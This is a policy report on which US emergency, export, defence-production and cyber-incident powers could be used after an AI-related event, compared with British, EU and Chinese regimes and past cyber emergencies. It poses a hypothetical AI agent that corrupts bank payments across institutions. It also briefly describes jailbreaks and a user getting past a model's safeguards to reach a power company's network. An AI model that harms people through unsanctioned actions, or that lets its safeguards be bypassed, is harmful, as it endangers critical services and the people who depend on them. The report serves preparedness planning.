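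The Commerce Department normally keeps a public list of controlled items. To add an emerging technology, officials from several departments first identify it as essential to national security, in a process that must include a public comment period. While this process runs, the Act allows the commerce secretary to impose interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required". A separate clause allows the department to give such notice to individual exporters more generally. These clauses are the legal basis of the "is informed" letter.

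The company must comply once it receives the letter. To keep exporting, it must apply for a licence, and other departments can take part in the review. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system within the Commerce Department, says the department's regulations require officials to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days. That is a long wait for a company whose customers use its product every hour. Breaking the rules carries the same maximum criminal penalties as breaking an IEEPA order.

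Just Security describes the letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They typically name specific customers that may have links to weapons of mass destruction, and they often precede a broader public rule. Each letter binds only its recipient, so competitors can face different restrictions. Fischer, a trade lawyer, told Export Compliance Daily (2023) that a company with a letter might be barred from selling its product in China while a rival went on selling there. She added that the items in the letters were not on the control list, so a company could not learn of the restriction by reading the rules.

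The recipient has few ways to challenge a decision. Congress exempted most of what the department does under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires agencies to consult the public and lets people challenge agency decisions in court. A company can appeal an administrative action within 45 days, but the appeal goes to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security itself. The company can still argue in court that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers under the statute. The licence files are confidential, although congressional committees can demand them.

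An export letter governs who outside the country, or which foreigners inside it, may receive something. With one exception, it does not govern what Americans do with a product at home. The exception is that the secretary can require Americans to get a licence for any activity that may support the making of missiles or of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must refuse the licence if the help would be material. A model that gave real assistance to a bioweapons project might fall under that clause. The Act also borrows IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, so the argument that helped TikTok could also be used against export controls.

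The eCFR's *Is-informed notices*, part of the rules on connected vehicles, also lets the same bureau notify individual carmakers and hardware importers by private letter. Those rules rest on an IEEPA emergency, so officials can now use such letters both under declared emergencies and as ordinary security measures.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to make sure the armed forces got steel and other materials before civilian buyers did. A president can still use it to make a company accept a government contract and fill it ahead of other orders, to allocate materials, services and facilities, and to lend or spend money to expand production. The Act does not require a declared emergency. The president only needs to find that a step promotes "the national defense", a term that Congress has widened to include protecting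 critical infrastructure.

A less familiar part of the Act allows the government to demand information from industry. President Biden used it as the legal basis for the reporting duty in his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which also required developers to explain how they protected their model weights. The order applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and set a lower limit for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

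Biden's critics objected that he was using the Act to regulate software, when Congress had written it to get things made. The objection is stronger against an order to halt an AI system than against a questionnaire. A government lawyer might try to use the allocation power to move computing capacity away from a laboratory, but in the general civilian market the Act limits that power to scarce and critical materials. No court has considered whether the power extends that far. In an AI-related event, the Act is more useful for finding out what happened and prioritizing a victim's repairs than for stopping the system responsible.

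### Supply-chain designations

Several statutes let the government refuse to buy from a company it considers a security risk. One covers the Defense Department's most sensitive computer systems. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier if there is a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert the product. The secretary must first find in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and must also notify Congress. A 2018 law created a similar process for other federal agencies, under which the supplier receives notice and can challenge the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington.

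A supply-chain risk designation is a purchasing decision, so it might barely affect a company that sells nothing to the government. If the company does sell to the government, the designation can also harm contractors who use its products in government work. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, according to Just Security. Because the power's wording refers to an adversary, it is an odd fit for a model that fails without outside interference.

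### Disasters and communications

The Stafford Act of 1988 governs federal help after disasters such as hurricanes and floods. A state governor usually asks for it, though the president can act alone where the federal government has the main responsibility. The Act defines a "major disaster" as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. It defines an "emergency" much more loosely, as any occasion when the president thinks federal help is needed to save lives or protect property. An AI failure that cut off a city's water might qualify as an emergency. The Act provides money, equipment and staff, but no power to give orders to the company that made the AI system.

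Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. The president can do the same to any wire communication facility, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The government has to compensate the owners. Congress wrote the section for telegraph offices and telephone exchanges, and nobody knows whether a court would apply it to a data centre.

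### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it can compel | Speed | Review | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat, largely foreign in source | President, who usually delegates the work | Asset freezes, bans on transactions and production of records, mostly where a foreigner has an interest | Same day | Courts can ask whether the statute allows the measure; Congress gets reports | One year, renewable without limit |
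| "Is informed" letter | Finding that an export needs a licence on security grounds | Commerce secretary | A licence before exporting or giving foreigners access | On notice | Appeal inside the department; narrow claims in court | When Commerce withdraws it |
| Defense Production Act | Finding that the step promotes national defence | President or a department he chooses | Priority for government orders; information from companies | Days | Courts | Most powers lapse unless Congress renews them |
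| Supply-chain designation | Risk that an adversary will subvert a product | Defense secretary or another agency head | Exclusion from some federal contracts | Weeks, or less if urgent | Varies by statute, often narrow | When the agency lifts it |
| Stafford Act | Disaster or emergency that needs federal help | President, usually after a governor asks | Nothing from private companies | Hours to days | Very limited | When the president ends the aid |
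| Communications Act, section 706 | Proclaimed war or threat of war; for radio, any national emergency | President | Closure or government control of facilities | Same day | Untested for modern networks | For wire, six months after the threat ends |

### A bank network fails

A hypothetical case involving no foreigners shows how these powers would combine. An American company builds an AI agent that several American banks use to match incoming and outgoing payments. One Friday afternoon, the agent starts altering payment instructions. Copies at different banks react to one another's changes, and by evening nobody knows which balances are correct.

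The president could declare a national emergency within the hour, but he would then have to name the statute whose powers he meant to use. The obvious candidate is IEEPA, which applies only to threats that come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and this one does not. Even without that limit, its clause on bank transfers covers only those that involve a foreign interest, so he could block a payment from Ohio to Frankfurt but not one from Ohio to Texas.

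An "is informed" letter could cut off foreign users' access to the agent by midnight, which would protect banks in Toronto and London but not American banks. Under the Defense Production Act, the government could help with repairs by ordering a cloud company to serve the banks first and by demanding the developer's records. Federal agencies could stop buying from the developer. If people could not buy food, the government might be able to fund emergency help under the Stafford Act. To use section 706 against the network's cables, the president would have to proclaim that a software fault had created a threat of war.

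The closest fit is the Emergency Banking Act of 1933, which lets the president proclaim an emergency period during which banks in the Federal Reserve System may do business only as the Treasury secretary allows. The president could use this power to close every affected bank until engineers had removed the AI agent. It is in effect easier for the president to shut down the banks than the AI, a gap that a proposed shutdown power would fill. Bank supervisors would probably act first, using their ordinary regulatory powers to tell the banks to disconnect the agent.

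This analysis would change if investigators found that hackers abroad had fed the agent false instructions. The threat would then have a substantial foreign source and IEEPA would apply, even though the damage to the banks would be the same. Presidents already use IEEPA against people who carry out cyber attacks from abroad. American law therefore gives officials a reason to look hard for a foreign connection in the first days of an AI-related event, when the evidence is likely to be weakest.

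### The dispute over breadth

Critics of these laws come from both left and right. The Brennan Center has asked why emergencies are so easy for presidents to declare and so hard for Congress to end, and has proposed changes to IEEPA to prevent abuse. Chachko objects to what she calls the domestication of emergency power. Before 2010 nearly all declarations concerned traditional foreign threats, but 16 in the last 15 years dealt with wholly or partly domestic matters such as supply chains and industrial policy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, imagines a future president who bans imports of petrol cars by linking fossil fuels to foreign adversaries, and argues that she could have followed the Court's reasoning if it had upheld the tariffs. Such a ban may be possible even after the ruling, because IEEPA expressly allows a president to "prohibit" imports and the Court took away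 only the power to tax them.

Defenders of broad emergency powers argue that lawmakers cannot foresee every crisis. Casey and colleagues trace the argument to John Locke, who wrote in the seventeenth century that legislatures are too slow for some crises and that it is "impossible to foresee, and so by laws to provide for, all accidents". If Congress had tried to list every threat when it passed IEEPA in 1977, it would not have listed an AI agent that rewrites bank payments. Some scholars add that presidents often use IEEPA to carry out what Congress wants, and Congress has many times directed them to impose sanctions under it. In the tariff litigation, the government made a related argument, which The Daily Signal summarises as being about presidential power in foreign affairs and national emergencies. Even Chachko accepts that emergency statutes are meant to be broad, so she thinks a demand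 for clear authorisation suits them poorly.

Locke's argument is a good reason for a vague trigger, but a much weaker one for letting an emergency last for decades. Even a threat that nobody could have foreseen is familiar after a year, and Congress has had that time to legislate. Under one option that Casey and colleagues list, a president could still declare an emergency at once, but it would lapse unless Congress voted to approve it. That would preserve the speed that defenders value and address the critics' best complaint, which is that Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end an emergency.

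Requiring Congress to approve declared emergencies would not restrict export letters. The June controls on Anthropic needed no emergency declaration, so Congress would not have voted on them. If Congress made declared emergencies harder to sustain but left the export statute unchanged, presidents would have one more reason to handle AI by private letter.

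## Official plans: how governments grade incidents and who takes charge

Before officials use their powers under emergency statutes, somebody has to hear about an event, judge how serious it is and bring the right agencies together. The United States has a detailed system for doing this after a cyber incident but has published no equivalent for AI. An AI-related event therefore gets a federal severity grade only if it also counts as a cyber incident.

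### The American system for cyber incidents

President Obama set up the system in July 2016 through Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), the *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination*. The directive defines a cyber incident as any event on a network that endangers computer systems or their data, whether by exposing them, corrupting them or making them unavailable. The definition does not require an attacker, so an AI agent that corrupts a bank's records by accident could qualify.

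Officials grade incidents from 0 to 5, using definitions that CISA sets out in its notification guidelines.

| Level | Name | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency (black) | An imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives |
| 4 | Severe (red) | Likely to have a significant impact on health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
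| 3 | High (orange) | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these, or on public confidence |
| 2 | Medium (yellow) | May have an impact |
| 1 | Low (green) | Unlikely to have an impact |
| 0 | Baseline (white) | Highly unlikely to have an impact, or unsubstantiated |

Neighbouring levels often differ by only a word or two, such as "demonstrable" and "significant". Public confidence stops being a criterion at level 4, so an event that harmed only public confidence could not be graded above level 3. To make grading more consistent, CISA calculates a score from eight attributes, including how badly a service has failed, how hard recovery will be, who caused the incident and how much other sectors depend on the victim.

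Officials can also grade a credible report of a threat, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET Presidential Policy Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). They could therefore grade a warning that hackers were about to use a new AI model against banks, but probably not the discovery that the model was capable of such an attack, unless someone seemed likely to carry one out.

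A former official, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the scale helps a dozen agencies respond alike, since a news headline can alarm an agency head while specialists who see incidents every day can become too used to them. The numbering is less helpful when an incident also causes physical damage, because the cyber and physical scales run in opposite directions. In an annex to the national response plan hosted by NASEO, an association of state energy officials, the worst cyber incident is Level 5 and the worst physical disaster is Level 1.

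At level 3 and above, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence take the lead roles described earlier. The FBI leads the investigation because significant incidents often raise the possibility that a foreign government is involved. That assumption fits espionage better than a software fault.

A standing committee, the Cyber Response Group, handles policy. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) lists members from the main security departments and from the Treasury, Commerce and Energy. For a particular incident, officials form a temporary Cyber Unified Coordination Group, as they did after the SolarWinds hack in 2020. The National Security Council's senior committees or the Cyber Response Group can order one, and two participating agencies can request one. Officials must also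 form one when a significant incident hits infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. The coordination group includes the agency responsible for the affected sector, such as the Treasury for banks, and can include the companies involved. It dissolves when the incident no longer needs more than one agency, and the Cyber Response Group then receives a review within 30 days.

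PPD-41 still appears to be in force. In 2025 CISA cited it as a basis for the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's directive on AI in national security, rescinded a Biden memorandum on AI but did not change PPD-41. However, the response plan is older than today's AI models. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) was a draft open for public comment until February 2025.

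CISA, the agency that would give victims technical help, has also shrunk. It lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director by June 2026, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. Trump's proposed 2027 budget would cut another $707 million from the agency, CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) reported.

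### A declaration that mostly brings money

In November 2021 Congress gave the Homeland Security secretary the power to formally declare a significant cyber incident after consulting the National Cyber Director, a White House official. The secretary must determine that an incident has happened or is likely to happen imminently, and that other available resources are probably insufficient to respond. The secretary must make the decision personally and publish it within 72 hours, without naming any affected company. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it.

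The declaration is a legal status, so it resembles a declared emergency more than a severity grade. But it mainly opens a fund that can pay for technical help and replacement equipment. CISA also coordinates the federal repair work. Neither CISA nor the secretary gains any power to make an AI company switch off a model.

No secretary appears to have used it. Congress provided $20 million a year for the fund, and OpenOMB shows that a quarter of one per cent of each instalment goes to the department's inspector general, leaving $19.95 million. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025) lists that amount as still available from the 2022 instalment on 30 September 2025, and a budget record from OMB (2025) gives the same figure for 2023. A secretary could declare an incident and spend nothing, but that would be odd after finding that other resources were probably insufficient.

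The 2021 law may also fit an AI accident less well than PPD-41 does. It borrows a definition of "incident" that covers harm done to a system "without lawful authority" or a breach of law or security policy. A bank's AI agent has permission to use the payment system, so lawyers could argue over whether its mistakes count as incidents. The law also excludes military, intelligence and other national security systems.

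### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's six categories depend partly on who has suffered the attack. Below Category 1, a Category 2 attack has a serious impact on central government, essential services, a large part of the population or the economy. Category 3 covers a serious impact on a large organisation or local government, Category 4 a medium-sized organisation and Category 5 a small one. The same malware could therefore get a different grade at a supermarket chain than at a village shop. In Categories 2 and 3 the NCSC normally leads, together with the National Crime Agency, and ministers can convene COBR. COBR has no legal powers of its own, so the ministers who attend use their departments' powers.

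For anything beyond that, they would need the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to welfare includes disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy. The threat does not have to come from abroad, so a purely domestic banking failure that would fall outside IEEPA could qualify. If the need is urgent and existing laws are inadequate or too slow, ministers can make temporary regulations with nearly the force of an Act of Parliament. These lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, compared with a year for an American declaration. The British powers are also hard to invoke in practice, and the government did not use them even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

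The European Union deals with AI incidents and cyber crises separately. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. They normally have 15 days to report, or 10 after a death and two after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. National market surveillance authorities receive these reports and can have a dangerous system withdrawn from sale. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These are ordinary regulators, but they can remove products from the market, a power that American officials have had to look for in export law.

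In June 2025, the EU's member states agreed on a new blueprint for cyber crises that overwhelm one country or significantly affect at least two. National incident-response teams share technical information, the EU-CyCLONe network coordinates the agencies that manage the crisis, and ministers take political decisions in the Council. A harmful AI model could trigger both procedures, but member states remain responsible for their own national security, so the EU could not declare an emergency on their behalf.

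China is the only one of the four known to mention AI in its general emergency plan. Its cyber incident reporting rules, which took effect in November 2025, don't mention AI, but they cover software faults as well as attacks, so many AI failures would fall under them. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four. The rules sort incidents into four grades, partly by numbers such as hours of disruption, people affected and money lost. These numbers make a grade easier to check than the descriptive terms in the American scale do, but they are little help in grading a dangerous capability that has not yet caused harm.

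### What the June 2026 directives assign

President Trump issued two AI directives in early June 2026. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mainly concerns models that can find and exploit software flaws. NSPM-11 concerns the government's own use of AI for defence and intelligence. Together they assign tasks to most of the security agencies.

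| Body | Order of 2 June | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Run a clearinghouse for software flaws; help design the testing of new models | Contribute to a joint security strategy |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decide which models count as "covered frontier models" | Help companies protect their models; help write security standards and test methods |
| Homeland Security, mainly CISA | Order civilian agencies to improve their defences; help hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools | Contribute to the joint strategy |
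| Defense Department | Protect its own networks | Buy new models faster; update its rules on autonomous weapons |
| Director of National Intelligence | No task | Track threatening foreign AI; help lead the joint strategy |
| Energy | No task | Help plan secure computing facilities and apply AI to security missions |
| Justice | Give priority to prosecuting hackers who use AI | No task |
| Commerce | Advise on the testing of new models | No task |
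| Office of Personnel Management | Hire more cyber specialists | Set up a reserve of outside AI experts |

Under the order, the NSA director decides which models qualify based on their cyber abilities. A developer may voluntarily show the government a qualifying model up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The House Republican Policy Committee calls this an "early look" in its summary of the order. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence, and it doesn't cover models that are dangerous only for reasons other than their cyber abilities. Horizon expects that different agencies would take part if the next alarm concerned biology.

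Neither document puts anyone in charge after an AI-related event. The word "incident" does not appear in the order. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from failures and attacks that affect AI systems, but its instructions never use the term. The reserve of outside experts could help in a crisis. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which may contain a response plan.

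The memorandum tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation, but it might complicate the response to an incident. A developer that discovered a dangerous fault in such a system might have to ask permission before switching it off.

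The written division of work was also a poor guide to which departments acted. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic, although Horizon notes that neither document gave the department's export-control bureau a task. The order gave no role to the National Security Council, the president's usual forum for coordinating security agencies. The Treasury, which had little to do with AI policy six months earlier, had become one of the main departments involved.

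### Duties to report and no plan to respond

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, points out that California, New York and the EU require companies by law to report AI incidents, but the US has no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. California's law gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

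California officials may pass a report they receive to the federal government, but no published plan determines which federal agency would take charge of it. Federal reporting duties are unsettled even for cyber incidents. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*, 2025). In February 2026 its acting director, Gottumukkala (2026), told a House committee that the work was still unfinished.

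The fullest assessment of the government's capacity is *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It called the status quo "insufficient". Most of the expertise was in a handful of companies, and the government depended on them to share information voluntarily. The government's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received about $10 million a year. The paper proposed giving it $59.2 million, enough for 100 staff, including ten specialists each in cyber security and biology.

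Egan and colleagues also found that CISA's response playbooks, which give federal agencies step-by-step guidance, covered confirmed or suspected malicious activity. An AI system that fails by itself does not fit that description, even though PPD-41 could cover it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told agencies to update the playbooks for AI. Egan and colleagues wanted a new definition of an AI incident that covered attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse that threaten infrastructure or national security. They warned that investigators may not know at first whether AI was involved.

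The government also has less ability to learn from incidents than it had in 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, completed three major investigations. One found that a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers into government email. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, and some became reluctant during its inquiry into Chinese intrusions at telephone companies. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025, before that inquiry had finished. CNAS has proposed a replacement board for AI incidents, with full-time members and the power to issue subpoenas. The June directives created neither such a board nor the working group on AI and national security that the report recommended.

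### An incident regime built on safety claims

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a different trigger for government action. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. The argument would rest on specific claims, such as that the model cannot help someone with technical skills but no security training to find and exploit software flaws. Any later event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident.

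The company would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency containment, investigate the cause with extensive access to the model, and then require every relevant AI company to improve its safeguards. Ortega models these steps on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, where operators report near misses as well as accidents.

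Such a trigger would catch events that severity scales miss. If a user got past a model's safeguards, found a way into a power company's network, and reported it without touching anything, a cyber analyst might find little harm to grade, but the model's developer would still have learned that its claim about the safeguards was wrong.

The trigger would also depend heavily on how companies write their claims. Vague claims are hard to disprove, and a danger that nobody thought of would not appear in the case at all. But almost every new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) weakens some claim a little, so the agency could receive hundreds of trivial reports unless the law set a minimum severity for reporting. The proposal covers only publicly released models, though Ortega notes that companies could write such cases for models they use internally, which would matter for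 accidents during training or testing. The regime would need an act of Congress, and the June order shows that the White House has little interest in making companies do anything before a release.

### Grading the bank failure

The American and British systems would treat quite differently the bank failure from the previous section, in which an AI agent starts altering payments on a Friday afternoon. Suppose the agent serves large banks in both countries and nobody has hacked it.

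| Criterion | Friday evening | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| US: loss of service | Banks cannot rely on their payment records | Raises it, because a critical service is affected |
| US: loss of information | Balances are wrong, but nobody has stolen them | Unclear, because most of the options describe theft or destruction |
| US: recovery | Nobody can predict how long repairs will take | Raises it |
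| US: who caused it | No attacker | Gives analysts little to assess |
| US: dependence of other sectors | Employers and shops need payments | Raises it |
| UK: type of event | An accident | May exclude it, because the categories describe attacks |
| UK: who is affected | Several large banks and their customers | Category 3, or 2 if much of the economy suffers |
| UK: duration | A few hours | Rules out Category 1 for now |

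American officials would probably start at level 3, since a demonstrable effect on economic security is likely. They could move to level 4 over the weekend if the effect looked significant. Level 5 requires an imminent threat, so they could declare it on Sunday night if they expected payments to fail across the country on Monday morning. A British Category 1 attack must already have caused sustained disruption or affected national security, so the NCSC might have to wait several days longer to assign that grade.

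British officials might never use the cyber scale once they knew there was no attacker. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulators would manage the failure, and ministers could still call COBR. In the United States, the FBI would have no attacker to pursue, but CISA could help with repairs and the Treasury would join the coordination group. These arrangements would not give the group power over the agent's developer. The banks' supervisors would have more influence, and they would probably learn of the failure early, because a 2022 rule requires American banks to report serious computer incidents to them within 36 hours.

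An earlier warning might receive no grade at all. Suppose the developer's engineers had noticed in a test on Thursday morning that copies of the agent were reacting to one another's changes. No payment had gone wrong yet, so an American analyst would probably have rated the event level 0 or 1. If the agent ran on a frontier model and the developer had claimed in its national security case that this could not happen, Ortega's rule would have required the developer to notify the government by Friday morning, a few hours before the first payment changed.

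## The historical record: cyber and technology emergencies since 2007

For almost two decades, the damage done by a serious cyber attack has been a poor guide to whether a government declares an emergency. The mayor of St. Paul, Minnesota, declared one in 2025 after hackers broke into the city's computers, but President Obama did not declare one in 2015 over the theft of security files on more than 21 million people. Presidents have also declared emergencies over telephone equipment, power transformers and investment in foreign AI companies without citing any attack.

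The table sets out nine attacks since 2007. The days run from the date on which the attack began or came to light.

| Attack | Harm | Whom officials blamed | Main response | Days to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, April 2007 | Banks, ministries and news sites disrupted for about three weeks | Russia, which denied it | Technical defence with help from allies | No emergency |
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | Wiped computers, leaked emails and films | North Korea | Sanctions; then a general cyber emergency | 39; 128 |
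| US personnel records, 2015 | Theft of files on about 22 million people | China, informally | Repairs, a resignation, talks with China | No emergency |
| Louisiana schools, July 2019 | Locked school computers | Criminals | State emergency | 3 |
| SolarWinds, December 2020 | Spies in nine federal agencies and about 100 companies | Russian foreign intelligence | Order to disconnect the software; then sanctions | Same day; 123 |
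| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Fuel shortages in the south-east | DarkSide, a criminal group | Regional transport emergency; then binding pipeline rules | 2; 20 |
| Costa Rica, April 2022 | Tax and customs systems down | Conti, a criminal group | National emergency | 20 |
| Albania, July 2022 | Government online services down | Iran | Break in diplomatic relations | 54 |
| St. Paul, July 2025 | City systems down | Interlock, a criminal group | City emergency; National Guard | 4 |

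### Emergencies declared after an attack

Costa Rica is the clearest case of a national emergency over a cyber attack. The attackers used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They first hit the Finance Ministry on 18 April 2022, and the ministry had to work by hand (MSSP Alert, *Costa Rica Ransomware Attack*). It also postponed the tax filing deadline (CCDCOE, *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*). The attackers took 672 GB of data from several public bodies and published almost all of it (INCIBE, *Costa Rica declares state of national cyberemergency*, 2022).

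Costa Rican President Carlos Alvarado refused to pay the hackers a reported $10 million. The Record's *Costa Rica's new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022) reported that he accused them of trying to destabilise the country during the change of government. He did not declare an emergency in his remaining three weeks in office, but his successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared one on 8 May, the day he was sworn in. The change of president probably explains the date better than the damage does, because the tax and customs systems had been in trouble since April.

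Costa Rican governments usually keep emergency declarations for natural disasters, and had used one for COVID-19. Córdoba (2022) wrote in the Associated Press report *Costa Rica declares emergency in ongoing cyber attack* that the declaration would "in theory" let the government react more nimbly, but four days later Chaves had still not named the members of the emergency commission. Some foreign help did not depend on the declaration. The US State Department had already offered $10 million on 6 May for information about Conti's leaders, according to ITPro's *Costa Rica declares state of emergency following Conti ransomware attack*. On 31 May another gang, Hive, hit the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, and staff went back to paper records.

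American governors and mayors have used emergency declarations in much the same way. In July 2019, ransomware locked computers in several Louisiana school districts a few weeks before the start of term. Governor John Bel Edwards declared a statewide emergency, which let the National Guard, the state police and state technology staff help the schools. In St. Paul, staff noticed an intruder on 25 July 2025, and the city shut down its systems to contain the damage. Mayor Melvin Carter declared a local emergency on 29 July, and Governor Tim Walz sent the National Guard's cyber specialists. The city refused to pay the ransom, and the attackers published 43 GB of its files.

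The attacks in Costa Rica, Louisiana and St. Paul hit public bodies' own computers. Those bodies needed money, specialists and a way around their own purchasing rules, all of which an emergency declaration can provide. They did not need to compel a company to act. If the dangerous system belonged to an AI developer, officials would most need that power to compel, and these declarations offer little evidence of how they would get it.

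The Sony case led to a national emergency that covered cyberattacks from any foreign country. In November 2014 hackers wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures, leaked emails and unreleased films, and threatened cinemas that planned to show a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December. Obama imposed sanctions on the country on 2 January 2015, using an emergency over North Korea that had been in force since 2008, so he did not need to declare a new one. On 1 April he declared a separate emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad, which allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of foreign hackers whatever their nationality.

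Obama's order declaring a national emergency over malicious cyber activity did not mention the Sony hack, although people usually trace the emergency to it. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) describes the threat as the "increasing prevalence and severity" of such activity, a trend rather than a single event. The Treasury sanctioned nobody under the order until December 2016, after Russia had interfered in the presidential election.

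The same notice lists Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the steps presidents have taken under the cyber emergency. Part of the order would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. Biden therefore used an emergency declared over hacking eight years earlier to support an AI rule, without any AI incident to justify a new declaration.

### Emergencies declared with no single incident

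Several emergencies had no triggering attack. On 15 May 2019 President Trump declared one over foreign telecommunications and computing products, when his officials were mainly worried about Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. Biden (2024), in *Continuation of the National Emergency*, described the threat as the "unrestricted acquisition and use" of such technology. The Commerce Department published its first rules under the emergency in January 2021 and first banned a company's products, Kaspersky's antivirus software, in June 2024. The connected-vehicle rules, with their private letters to carmakers, are also based on this emergency.

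President Trump declared an emergency on 1 May 2020 over the bulk-power system, which consists of high-voltage transmission lines and the power stations that keep them reliable. That December the Energy Department barred some utilities that supply military sites from buying certain Chinese equipment. President Biden suspended Trump's order on his first day in office and let the emergency lapse in May 2021.

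On 26 August 2026 Trump again declared a national emergency over the bulk-power system. In the new order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), he writes that foreign actors are increasingly "creating and exploiting vulnerabilities" in the grid. He says that imported equipment "might have digital backdoors" that a foreign country could use to access it remotely, and that a trade disruption could cut off supplies. He also argues that a successful attack would do more harm now because data centres, AI, advanced manufacturing and defence production have made the country more dependent on electricity. AI appears in the order only as a source of electricity demand. He names no attack and no backdoor that anyone has found.

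The order lets the energy secretary block purchases of equipment from suppliers tied to countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, or to other governments that he considers a threat. He must first determine that a transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. He can also order utilities to monitor, disconnect or replace equipment they have already installed, after considering whether the electricity supply would remain reliable. He has until 24 December to publish any rules needed. Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026) places the order in a broader federal trend that includes the connected-vehicle rules and new restrictions on foreign-made power inverters and robots.

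The 2023 outbound investment emergency is the one most directly about AI. Treasury rules under it took effect on 2 January 2025, almost 17 months after Biden declared the emergency. They ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain advanced chips, quantum technology and AI, including systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Other investments require only a notice to the Treasury. In December 2025 Congress wrote an outbound investment programme into law, which is the usual remedy for an emergency that has gone on too long. Trump still renewed the emergency in August 2026.

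| Emergency | Declared | First major use | Renewals by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber sanctions | April 2015 | Sanctions, December 2016 | 11 |
| Telecoms supply chains | May 2019 | First company-specific ban, June 2024 | 7 |
| Bulk-power system | May 2020 | Ban for some utilities, December 2020 | None; lapsed in 2021 |
| Outbound investment | August 2023 | Rules in force, January 2025 | 3 |
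| Bulk-power system, second declaration | August 2026 | Rules due by 24 December 2026 | None yet |

Presidents of both parties routinely renew these emergencies. Biden renewed the investment emergency he had declared with *Continuation of the National Emergency* (Federal Register, 2024), and Trump renewed it again with a notice that had the same title and an almost identical opening (Federal Register, 2025). In May 2026, Trump extended the telecoms emergency for another year, still warning of "potentially catastrophic effects".

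The cyber emergency entered its twelfth year in April 2026. The president published the renewal notice in the Federal Register on the same day as renewals of the emergencies over Russia, South Sudan and the trade deficit, and proclamations for National Agriculture Day and Greek Independence Day, according to an index from the legal database vLex (2026). He had used the trade-deficit emergency, among others, to justify tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down a month earlier.

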